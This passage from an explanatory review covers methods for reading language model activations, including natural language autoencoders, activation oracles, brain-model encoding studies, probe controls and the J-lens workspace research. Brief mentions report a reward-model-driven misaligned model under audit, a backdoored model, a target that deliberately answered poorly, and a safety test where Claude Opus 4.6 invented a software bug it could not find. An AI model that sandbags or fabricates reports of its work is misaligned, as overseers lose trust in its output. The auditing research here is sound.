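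Flow-NLA adds random noise to the activation, and the reconstructor uses the description to remove it. Knowing that the activation is horizontal now helps, because it rules out vertical directions that might otherwise seem plausible from the noisy vector. The method approximates the probability of the activation given the text, so it is closer to the likelihood in the story decoder. On three open models, it kept much of the gain in usefulness with a smaller increase in false claims.

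### Layers, cost and what words may not capture

An autoencoder usually reads one layer, and the choice of layer can determine what it finds. In the audit of the misaligned Haiku, the successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the network. Versions trained two-thirds of the way up identified individual habits but not the reward models behind them. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar dependence on layer in Qwen models that hid a secret word. For six of the words, an autoencoder trained on layer 24 did better when it received an activation from an earlier layer. They then built a version that reads 28 layers at once, which improved the results for these words and matched or beat the original on most other tests.

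More training does not always help either. In their experiments, every score rose during the first 100 steps, but the autoencoder later got worse at mentioning how Qwen might have solved a mathematics problem, even though its reconstructions kept improving. They suggest that training replaces such information with details that do more to reduce the reconstruction error.

Natural language autoencoders need a lot of computation, which limits how much of a transcript anyone can read with them. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, or about 580 GPU hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts. Averaging neighbouring activations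 reduces the number of descriptions, but it can dilute a signal that appears at only one token. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging helped reveal when Qwen had made up a result, which affected a whole stretch of text, but made secret words harder to find.

The verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model might be unable to name the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations. How often this happens is unknown. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained, and the score doesn't show whether the unexplained part is noise or information an auditor would want.

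### Turning an autoencoder into an oracle

Users cannot ask a natural language autoencoder questions, so its description may leave out the property they care about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore fine-tuned verbalizers for Opus 4.6 on the LatentQA questions, which turned them into activation oracles. These did better than an oracle that was trained on the same questions but had not first been trained to read activations.

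Reconstruction may not account for most of the benefit. Verbalizers given only the warm start sometimes did better than those trained further. Training the model to reproduce the tokens before an activation takes less compute and often worked about as well, although after two or three million examples some oracles prepared this way ignored the question and recited the text. Bauer and colleagues expect autoencoders to be a better starting point for oracles, but these results only modestly support that.

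The resulting oracles also had the same weaknesses as earlier ones. Rewording a question could shift their scores by 10 percentage points in either direction. In one test, the target had deliberately given a poor answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks. When the researchers asked the oracle why, it invented a reason involving memorable brand names.

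## Mapping brain recordings and model activations onto each other

The verbalizers described so far use ideas from brain decoding but no brain data. Some researchers connect brains and language models by using brain recordings to label a model's activations or by feeding brain activity into a model. Both approaches depend on the link between activations and brain activity that the story decoder used.

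### Building axes from brain recordings

In *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, Andric (2025) used magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of 12 people listening to 60 stories to define a set of scales for reading a language model. MEG measures the magnetic fields that the brain's electrical currents produce outside the head. It tracks neural activity millisecond by millisecond, whereas fMRI relies on a slower blood response.

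Andric measured how closely the signals at two sensors, a and b, keep in step by their phase-locking value:

PLV = | (1/T) Σₜ exp(i(φₐ(t) − φ_b(t))) |

Here φₐ(t) and φ_b(t) are the two signals' positions in their cycles at time t, and T is the number of time points. The value is 1 if one signal stays a quarter of a cycle ahead throughout, and close to 0 if the gap varies at random.

The method then takes four steps:

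1. A program computes these values across the sensors in two-second windows, for rhythms of 4 to 8 cycles per second, and compresses each window's values to 128 numbers.
2. Ridge regression learns to predict the 128 numbers from three properties of the words: how common a word is, its part of speech, and how much a GPT model's embedding changes. Averaging the predictions for each word, and then across listeners, gives an atlas with one vector per word.
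3. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds 20 axes in the atlas. ICA looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible, and engineers also use it to separate voices that several microphones recorded together.
4. A second ridge regression, the adapter, predicts a word's scores on the axes from its activation h in TinyLlama, a small open model: f(h) = Wh + b.

The adapter is an ordinary linear probe, except that its labels come from the atlas. Andric named each axis after the word property it tracked most closely.

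### Steering along the axes

To steer the model along axis k, Andric added the adapter's weights for that axis, Wₖ, to the activation at every token:

h → h + α Wₖ / ‖Wₖ‖

The strength α ranged from −5 to 5. The table shows the results for four axes at layer 11. The last column gives the difference, in standard deviations (Cohen's d), between texts steered in opposite directions.

| Axis | Correlation between predicted and actual scores on new words | Effect on the matching property of the text (d) |
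|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Grammatical words or content words | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Nouns or verbs | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Animate or inanimate | 0.62 | 0.17 |

The adapter predicted the animacy axis best, but steering along it had the smallest effect, so the model may make little use of that direction.

The axis for grammatical words also worked in two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and GPT-2, but the frequency axis had no effect in GPT-2. At layer 4 of TinyLlama, some effects were larger but in the opposite direction, so Andric gives them less weight.

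Andric separately compared the frequency axis with directions that required no brain data. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a negative change means the text is more predictable.

| Direction added at layer 11 | Change in word frequency (d) | Change in perplexity (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-derived axis | 0.92 | −0.22 |
| Text-trained probe for frequency | −0.30 | 0.45 |
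| Average for 50 common words minus average for 50 rare words | 1.67 | −0.07 |
| Random direction | −0.02 | Not reported |

Andric argues that the brain data filter out parts of the text probe's direction that don't affect the model's output. But the text probe is a weak baseline because it pushed the text the wrong way. Subtracting two averages also worked much better than the brain axis. The lower perplexity is weaker evidence than it seems, because common words are easier to predict. When Andric compared texts of similar perplexity, the model's shift along the axis remained (d = 0.57).

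### How much of the atlas comes from the brain?

The second step limits what these axes can show. Andric filled the atlas with the regression's predictions instead of the recordings, which are noisier. Each word's vector is therefore a weighted combination of the three text properties, and the brain recordings only determine the weights.

Andric rebuilt the atlas once for each property, leaving that property out. Without word frequency, the frequency axis almost disappeared (its correlation with the original was 0.19), so Andric calls that axis supervised. The two grammatical axes depended on the part-of-speech labels in the same way.

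The animacy axis looks more promising because animacy was not one of the inputs. The axis still separated animate from inanimate words after Andric controlled for frequency, word length and predictability (d = 0.53). However, all four axes changed little without the GPT embeddings (correlations of 0.82 to 0.95). Word frequency and part of speech are therefore nearly enough to produce even the animacy axis, perhaps because the part-of-speech labels separate personal names from other nouns.

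The signal from one source in the brain can also reach several MEG sensors at once and make them appear synchronised. With a measure less sensitive to this, and data from only four people, the frequency axis still resembled the original (0.74), but the other axes resembled theirs only weakly (0.35 to 0.48).

A more informative control would build the atlas from scrambled MEG recordings, much as Jo and colleagues trained their EEG decoder on noise. If the resulting axes steered the model equally well, the brain data would have added nothing. The random direction doesn't test this, because it lacks both the text properties and the brain data.

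### CorText, which answers questions about a scan

*Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation* (Bosch, Anthes et al., 2025) works in the opposite direction. It introduces CorText, which is similar to an activation oracle but for the brain. CorText feeds fMRI scans of a person looking at a photograph into Llama 3.1 8B, which then describes the photograph or answers questions about it.

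CorText divides the cortex into 100 regions. For each region, a small neural network converts the activity into a vector of the kind Llama uses for a token. CorText puts these 100 vectors in front of the question, and Llama answers as if they were part of the text. The researchers first trained mainly the small networks, then a LoRA adapter in Llama. They trained a separate system for each person, using captions and question-answer pairs for the photographs.

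fMRIFlamingo, which also fed scans into Llama, did no better with them than without. CorText passed a similar test. For one participant, its most common caption score was 0.81, compared with an average of 0.87 for captions written by people. A version trained on shuffled scans scored 0.46 and gave nearly the same sentence every time. A supplementary table lists lower averages, 0.65 for CorText and 0.38 for the control, but the gap is about as large. CorText also beat the control on questions about details, such as how many objects a picture contained.

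Many of its errors were near misses, such as confusing surfers with skateboarders. A system that sorts scans into familiar categories would make such errors, and Shirakawa and colleagues found this weakness in image reconstruction. To check for it, Bosch and colleagues removed all photographs of zebras, surfers or aeroplanes from the training data. A system trained without zebras described scans for zebra photographs as showing a horse or a giraffe, often in a suitable landscape.

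When asked to choose between "zebra", "airplane" and "surfer", the system trained without zebras picked the zebra every time it gave a valid answer. The system trained without surfers did equally well, and the one trained without aeroplanes was right 58 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. A system trained without any of the three categories also did well, which suggests that the others weren't just choosing the unfamiliar option. CorText can therefore extract some information about a new category, although it may need the question to include the category's name.

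The researchers also simulated brain stimulation by increasing the recorded activity at the 1 percent of locations that respond most strongly to faces. CorText then mentioned people more often in scenes that had none. When the researchers reduced the activity, CorText mentioned people less often in scenes that had them. This resembles steering, except that the researchers changed a recording rather than the brain that produced it. The experiment shows that CorText has learned what activity in these areas usually means, but it doesn't show what a person would see if someone stimulated them.

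### How well do activations predict brain activity?

Researchers measure how well a language model fits a brain by testing how accurately an encoding model predicts brain activity on new text. They often call the correlation between predicted and recorded activity a brain score.

In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) found that this score rises with the logarithm of model size. Using 20 hours of scans from each of three people, they raised the score about 15 percent by moving from a model with 125 million parameters to one with 30 billion. The score levelled off for larger models. They suspect the largest models produce too many features for the available data. With four delays, a 66-billion-parameter model gives the regression 36,864 features per voxel, but there were only about 33,000 brain images.

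Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) found a much earlier plateau in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*. Models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity as well as models with 14 billion, reaching about 92 percent of the estimated maximum, while those with 1 to 1.5 billion did worse. The study had only 3,737 training images per person, which may partly explain the early plateau. Higher brain scores also did not reliably lead to better decoding. When the researchers reconstructed stories from scans, the 1-billion-parameter Llama did almost as well as the 3-billion one, and the 8-billion one did worst.

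Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, looked at what kind of information produces the fit. They had language models rate every content word in a set of stories on 65 properties, such as whether it relates to faces, music, duration or something unpleasant. They then predicted the scans of seven listeners from Llama 2 7B's activations (L), from the ratings (S), and from both together. If r² is the share of variance that each version predicts, the part common to both sources is

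C = r²(L) + r²(S) − r²(L+S) = 0.039 + 0.028 − 0.039 = 0.028

The ratings therefore account for 0.028 of the 0.039 that Llama predicts, or 71 percent. The other 29 percent may partly reflect Llama's access to hundreds of earlier words, since the ratings used only ten words of context.

This suggests that most of the fit comes from fairly simple aspects of meaning. But Llama predicted only about 4 percent of the variance, even though the analysis left out the noisiest voxels. Kolling and Toneva also added up the ratings of all words heard during each image, so the totals depend on the number of words. Some of the 71 percent may therefore reflect the pace of speech rather than its meaning.

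### Timing and sentence position

Critics argue that such simple factors explain much of the fit in some well-known studies. In an influential 2021 study, Schrimpf and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL predicted brain activity best among 43 models, and that models better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better. They took this as evidence that the brain, too, works by prediction. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) and *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three datasets behind that study.

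One problem with the 2021 study was that it assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so neighbouring sentences from one passage could end up in both. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings made close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading. A model can therefore score well just by giving nearby sentences similar vectors.

To show this, the critics built a baseline that contains no information about the words. It gives similar vectors to sentences close together in a passage and unrelated vectors to sentences from different passages. With random splits, GPT-2 XL did not significantly outperform the baseline on any of the three datasets. When the critics held out whole passages instead, the baseline's score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

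Even with this correction, simple features explained most of what GPT-2 XL predicted. These features were the position of a word or sentence, the word rate (the number of words per recording) and, for the passages, GloVe vectors, which don't depend on context.

| Dataset | People | Explained by the timing baseline (random splits) | Explained by simple features (whole passages, sentences or stories held out) |
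|---|---|---|---|
| Reading passages, fMRI | 10 | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| Reading single sentences, electrodes on the brain | 5 | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| Listening to stories, fMRI | 5 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Position and word rate also explained over 98 percent of what an untrained GPT-2 XL predicted. Feghhi and colleagues attribute this to two features of GPT-2. It adds a vector for each position to its input, and one of its nonlinear functions gives every token's activation a positive average. Adding up a sentence's activations therefore reveals the sentence's position and length, even if the model has learned nothing about language. This is a simpler explanation for the success of untrained models than the one some researchers had proposed, that the transformer design itself resembles the brain.

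The link between next-word prediction and brain scores also disappeared on these datasets once Hadidi and colleagues corrected the splits and compared only models that use context.

### Replies to the criticism

In *Open reviews*, a public review of the preprint, Nastase (2025) agrees about the errors but warns against dismissing the whole field. Many laboratories already hold out whole stories or stretches of a recording, and many fMRI studies have controlled for word rate since 2016. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, for example, tested on separate stories and discarded the first 100 seconds of each, where the signal depends on position. Hadidi and colleagues checked 28 studies that used other datasets and found random splits in only one.

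Nastase also notes that the three datasets are small and unusual, with many isolated sentences or short passages. Larger studies, including one that scanned 100 people, have found the link with next-word prediction. Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three datasets. They add that position is not always a nuisance, since activity can build up over a sentence as the reader works out its meaning.

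A larger study suggests that the fit between models and brains is real but hard to interpret. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) analysed scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. A multilingual model predicted activity in many of the same brain areas in all three languages, even for parts of the recording held out from training. But its activations did not consistently predict brain activity better than word vectors that ignore context, and prediction scores changed little from layer to layer even though the activations changed. The researchers conclude that the model and the brain may share stable information about word meanings without processing language in the same way.

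Context showed no benefit, perhaps partly because the model received only one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average. In Hadidi and colleagues' corrected analysis, models that use context did beat word vectors on all three datasets.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tested the connection between brain fit and language ability by training language models to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting text well. These models became worse at tasks involving meaning and grammar, which the researchers take as evidence that a fit with the brain is necessary for language ability. But the training may have removed information about meaning that both the tasks and the brain predictions need. Oota and colleagues also found that compressing a model often harmed its grasp of grammar and discourse but left its brain score almost unchanged.

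### Why a good linear fit does not mean a shared code

Even a perfect fit, with every confound removed, would not show how each system organises meaning. Suppose two systems each represent a dog, a wolf and a van by two numbers, the first for whether the thing is an animal and the second for how wild it is.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (10, 1) | (1, 10) |
| Wolf | (10, 2) | (1, 20) |
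| Van | (0, 1) | (0, 10) |

Dividing the first number in A by 10 and multiplying the second by 10 gives B. A linear regression would predict either one from the other without error. The two systems contain the same information, but they differ in which things are alike. In A, the dog is 1 unit from the wolf and 10 from the van, while in B these distances are reversed.

Both systems could even behave identically and still represent their inputs differently. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed networks with two layers of weights, whose internal representation of an input x is h = W₁x and whose output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the representation to Qh but leaves the output the same, because the two changes cancel. They used this kind of freedom to arrange a network's internal representations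 in the shape of an elephant while it still solved its task. They also showed that similar representations can support different functions.

Real brain scores are far from perfect, which makes them even harder to interpret. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) compared image-recognition networks with one another and with brain recordings. One of them, AlexNet, predicted the brain recordings about as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet, so even if the brain were an AlexNet, researchers could not have told from the score.

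A linear fit can still support a weaker conclusion. *Beyond linear regression* argues that when two systems' representations match up to a linear transformation, similar demands may have shaped both. Braun and colleagues identify one such demand, the need to keep working when weights are disturbed. It leaves networks much less freedom in how they represent a task, and the similarities between their representations come to reflect the task itself. Brains and language models might resemble each other for this reason, but a regression that can stretch and rotate one system to fit the other cannot test whether they do.

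## Where the comparison between brain recordings and model activations fails

A regression treats brain scans and model activations alike, as lists of numbers, but the numbers come from very different measurements. Most of the differences make a language model easier to decode than a brain, though some also make a successful readout harder to interpret.

### One brain image against 20 tokens

The 2023 story decoder used 10,000 voxels from each brain image, and up to about 20 words contributed to an image. The largest version of GPT-2 computes 48 × 1,600 = 76,800 residual-stream values per token. If each word is one token, that is about 1.5 million values for 20 words.

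| | fMRI image | GPT-2 activations |
|---|---|---|
| Values for about 20 words | 10,000 | 1,536,000 |
| Delay | Signal peaks after 5 to 6 seconds | None |
| Second run on the same text | Different, because of noise | The same, given the same hardware and settings |
| Information about the text | 11 to 14 bits | Up to 312 bits |

The 11 to 14 bits come from Antonello and colleagues' estimates for their easiest participant. The 312 bits are the information needed to specify 20 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 (20 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 312). SipIt recovered random strings exactly from GPT-2 Small's activations, so the activations do contain that much information. Ordinary sentences are predictable and contain far fewer bits, so the gap between the two figures is smaller for them.

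Each voxel also pools about 200,000 neurons, more than the number of residual-stream values GPT-2 computes for a token. A neuron and an activation value are not equivalent units, but averaging over that many values would reduce GPT-2's whole residual stream for one token to a single number.

Activations mix words too, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens. But researchers also have the activations at those earlier positions, so SipIt can recover the words one at a time. A scan doesn't record the response to each word separately.

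Exact values also allow a search on a language model to confirm a match, which a brain decoder can never do. If a verbalizer invents a name, a noisy recording can't be the cause.

Only people with the model's weights have this advantage. Outside researchers cannot record the activations of a model such as Claude, which its developer offers only as a service.

### Unlimited data and exact edits

Researchers trained the story decoder on roughly 29,000 brain images per person, collected over sixteen hours of scanning, and a decoder fitted to one person barely worked on another without a converter. By contrast, Li and colleagues trained their inverter for Llama on 8.8 million passages and could have made more by running the model for longer.

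A language model also begins every run in the same state. Someone who hears a story twice remembers the first hearing, but processing a prompt does not change a model's weights. Researchers can therefore change one word, run the prompt again and attribute any later difference in the activations to that word.

Some methods need very little data because they use the model's equations. For the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a computer calculates the effects of small changes to an activation by working backwards through the network, as it does during training. According to *J-Space*, about 100 passages of ordinary text are enough for a usable lens. Nobody can calculate such effects for a brain, so neuroscientists would have to disturb neurons and measure what happened.

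In a language model, researchers can exchange one concept for another and leave the rest of the activation alone. Neuroscientists can rarely make such a precise change in a person's brain, because implanting electrodes requires surgery and magnetic pulses from outside the skull affect many neurons at once. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whom Anthropic invited to comment on its workspace research, write that an experiment like the one in language models "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Their essay opens *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

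### A chip that researchers could record completely

Complete access to a system does not guarantee an explanation of how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, challenged the popular belief that neuroscience mainly lacks data. They applied common neuroscience methods to a classic microprocessor, on which they could perform any experiment. Engineers already understand such a chip at every level, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods produced the right explanation.

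According to *A dynamical perspective*, a later review of research on gene activity in single cells, the methods did not produce a satisfying explanation of how the chip works. One experiment disabled the chip's transistors one at a time while it ran video games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as Donkey Kong. Calling one of these a Donkey Kong transistor would be a mistake, because a transistor performs a tiny general-purpose operation that this game happened to need.

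Researchers who study language models have the same complete access, but they can't check their findings against an engineer's diagram, as researchers can with a chip. A plausible but wrong description of an activation can therefore go unnoticed.

### Information that the system does not use

*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models*, by Kriegeskorte and Douglas, warns that decoding reveals "the products, not the process of brain computation". Suppose a decoder can tell which of two photographs someone is looking at, one of a cat and one of a dog. It could do this using signals from the retina, where the two pictures produce different patterns before the visual system has identified an animal. Testing the decoder on photographs of other cats and dogs is more informative, but the decoder might still rely on the shape of the ears while the brain region relies on the eyes.

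In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein reject the decoder's dictum, the principle that successful decoding shows what the brain represents. Their main example is V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Its neurons form columns that respond to lines at different angles, and fMRI decoders can identify the angle a person is seeing. But a typical voxel is more than 2 millimetres across, too coarse to resolve columns about 2 millimetres wide. Nobody knows whether the decoder is using an accidental imbalance in how voxels sample the columns, a bias across the brain's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the picture.

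Decoding accuracy can point to the wrong brain area. fMRI decoders identify the direction of motion better from V1, where fewer than half of the neurons are sensitive to motion, than from MT+, where most neurons encode its direction.

Model activations can be recorded exactly, which avoids the problems caused by coarse voxels. But Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that an activation may contain the whole prompt, including details the model never uses. Neuroscientists' main criticism of decoding is that the decoded feature may have no causal connection to what the system does, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* applies this criticism to probes.

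A decoder's weights can also be misleading. Suppose one voxel records a signal plus noise, s + n, and another records only the same noise, n. The best linear decoder recovers s by subtracting the second voxel from the first, so it gives the second a weight of −1 even though that voxel contains no information about the signal.

The same problem can occur with a probe on a language model. If a concept affects only the first of two activation values, the probe may still need weights of 1 and −1 to read it cleanly. Adding (1, −1) to the activation would then also change the second value, which the concept itself never does. This may be one reason Andric's text-trained probe for word frequency steered the text in the wrong direction.

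### Testing the probe with random labels

A probe that predicts a property from activations may have learned the task itself and be using the activations only to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random, so "dog" might always count as a preposition and "run" as an adjective.

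ELMo cannot have learned these arbitrary labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

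The three probes score almost the same on real labels, but the control shows that the large network could have reached its score mostly by memorising. The control also changes the comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may score well on the first layer simply because that layer makes the word itself easy to identify.

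*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that the random task is too unlike language. The real label for "love" depends on context, since it can be a noun or a verb, but its random label never changes, so the ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48 percent on random labels, which made it look like the least selective of the methods compared, although another of the paper's tests contradicted this. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

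Despite these objections, the control is a useful warning about verbalizers, which have billions of weights and far more capacity to learn answers themselves. Li and colleagues ran a similar control in their reverse experiment, where only the verbalizer had learned the invented facts.

High selectivity shows that a property is easy to read from the activations, but researchers have to change that property in the activations to find out whether the model uses it.

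### Swapping one concept for another

The J-lens makes such changes fairly precise. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines its matrix of average effects for layer l as

Jₗ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t ]

Here hₗ,t is the activation at layer l and token t, h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one, and E is the average over tokens and prompts. An activation can make a word more likely for reasons specific to one prompt. Averaging reduces prompt-specific effects and keeps those that recur across unrelated prompts.

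Multiplying the output matrix by Jₗ gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding a token's direction to an activation makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. To read an activation, the lens ranks the tokens by how strongly their directions are present.

To edit an activation, the researchers swap the amounts of two directions in it. Suppose the directions for "spider" and "ant" are perpendicular and have length 1, and the activation contains 5 units of the first and 1 of the second. The swap subtracts 4 units of "spider", adds 4 of "ant", and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Real directions overlap, so the program first solves for the two amounts jointly.

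A swap is a stronger test than a deletion because researchers can predict which new answer should appear. Deleting a direction can spoil an answer for many reasons, as disabling a transistor did. Gurnee and colleagues tested swaps on 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the animal that spins webs. The predicted answer became the model's first choice in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

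The direction for "spider" might contain a little of the answer "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model computes the animal before the number of legs. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on the open model Qwen3.6 27B. In the same collection of commentaries, he reports that the two kinds of swap were about equally effective on some of the prompts, so this control may not hold for every question or model.

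Another experiment separates readable information from used information. The model read a passage in Spanish that never named the language, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
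| Say whether the passage switches language (a French sentence was inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the lens showed the name of the language about equally often whatever the task. The swap shows that the direction for that name mattered for naming the language and reasoning about it, but not for writing in it. The model must have represented the language in some other form as well, since it still continued the passage correctly. Someone with only the readout would have wrongly concluded that the model used this direction in every task.

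The lens can also miss information that the model has, so a blank readout doesn't show that the information is absent. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in roughly the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65.

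To show that a model uses a decoded concept, researchers need to predict a swap's effect in advance and compare it with the effect of an unrelated change of the same size. They also need to test the behaviour they care about, as the Spanish passages show. A failed swap is harder to interpret because the lens direction may only roughly match the model's own.

### Checking a readout against a report

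People can tell researchers what they were thinking, as the story decoder's participants did with their imagined stories. These reports are useful but limited, since people are better at reporting what they have in mind than how their brains produced it. Dehaene and Naccache point to choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has switched the option they chose. They also note that a visual illusion can change what people report seeing without affecting how they reach for the object.

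Language models have a similar weakness. Earlier work at Anthropic found that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used. A model's report about the content of its state is also less trustworthy than a person's, because its training text is full of people describing thoughts and feelings. It can produce a convincing description that doesn't depend on its internal state.

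Researchers can compensate by setting the internal state themselves. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when they swapped that for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby". In another test, they told the model that they might have implanted a thought. While it read the question, they added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to its activations. The model reported the right word in most trials, and it didn't say the word earlier in its answer.

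The researchers also made the model claim to have detected a thought when they had implanted none. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", which had also been prominent in the lens while the model read the question. The false report therefore seems to have reflected something in the activations.

The lens is designed to find directions that make the model output particular words, so some agreement between the lens and the model's report is expected. This agreement is weaker confirmation than a match between a brain scan and a person's account, because the decoder and the account are more independent.

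A model's reports of its own experience are even harder to check. When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token in some of the middle layers, the model's descriptions of its own experience became flat and mechanical, and so did its descriptions of other people's experiences. The vivid language therefore depends on these directions, but this doesn't show that it reports the model's own state.

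### A small set of states that the model can report

The lens experiments led Gurnee and colleagues to compare language models with the global workspace, a theory of consciousness that Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version based on neurons. According to the theory, specialised processes in the brain work mostly in parallel and outside awareness. A few pieces of information at a time enter a shared workspace, where many processes can use them for speech, planning and reasoning.

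The researchers looked for a counterpart in what they call the J-space, the set of activations that can be built by adding together a small number of lens directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most about 10 percent of the variation in the model's activations. If it works like a workspace, it should have much more influence than its size suggests, but only on some tasks.

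To test this, they averaged activations from prompts about each concept to get a direction for it without using the lens. They then split each direction into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. For items that the model had been asked to think of, the J-space part contained only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Swapping that part still put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the much larger remainder.

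Instructions can change the contents. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the model copied the sentence correctly, and "orange" ranked first in the lens readout. When told to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Different operations can also use the same content. Swapping France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, these swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They were least reliable for numbers.

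Removing the strongest lens directions left the model nearly as good at answering multiple-choice questions and judging sentiment, but brought its accuracy on two-step questions close to zero. The model also got worse at analogies, translation and summaries. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

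This suggests that some of a model's unspoken reasoning is already in a form close to words, which may make it easier for a verbalizer to decode than the rest of the activation. The lens still produces only a list of words without grammar. It can show "spider", "legs" and "eight", but not how the model connects them. Similarly, the story decoder often recovers the elements of a scene but not who did what to whom.

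### How the model's workspace differs from the brain's

Dehaene and Naccache consider the finding a landmark because a workspace-like division emerged from training without anyone designing it. They also describe several differences, some of which affect how to read a model.

The brain keeps information active in its workspace through loops between regions. A transformer passes information through its layers once per token, without such loops. Having many layers can partly make up for this, and the model can also write a result in its output and read it back at later tokens. A thought in the brain may last long enough to affect several fMRI images, but a model's intermediate result may be readable in only a few layers at one token, so anyone decoding a model has to examine the right layers at the right token.

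A model also depends less than a brain does on keeping a concept active. Human working memory fades within seconds, but attention lets a model retrieve information from any earlier token. A concept can therefore disappear from the readout at one token and still influence the model later.

Global workspace theory predicts that the brain has specialised workspace neurons with long connections, concentrated in areas such as the prefrontal cortex. In a language model, the J-space shares the same values with everything else in the residual stream, so researchers can't isolate it by location and have to calculate its directions.

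Capacity is difficult to compare because several lens directions can describe one idea. About 25 directions are active at once, whereas most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. But when the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the lens at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer.

In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly, about a quarter of a second after a stimulus, which Dehaene and Naccache call ignition. They initially found no evidence of this in the model. Gurnee and colleagues then tested inputs that blended two countries. In early layers the activation followed the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model it usually settled on one country. A clear readout from a later layer can therefore come from an ambiguous input.

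The model forms no lasting memories of a conversation and has no body that produces pleasure or pain, so emotional words in its readouts call for caution. In one safety test, the lens showed "panic" as Claude Opus 4.6 decided to invent a software bug after failing to find one. In a person, that word would imply a racing heart and other bodily changes, but the readout alone shows only that the concept was active in the model.

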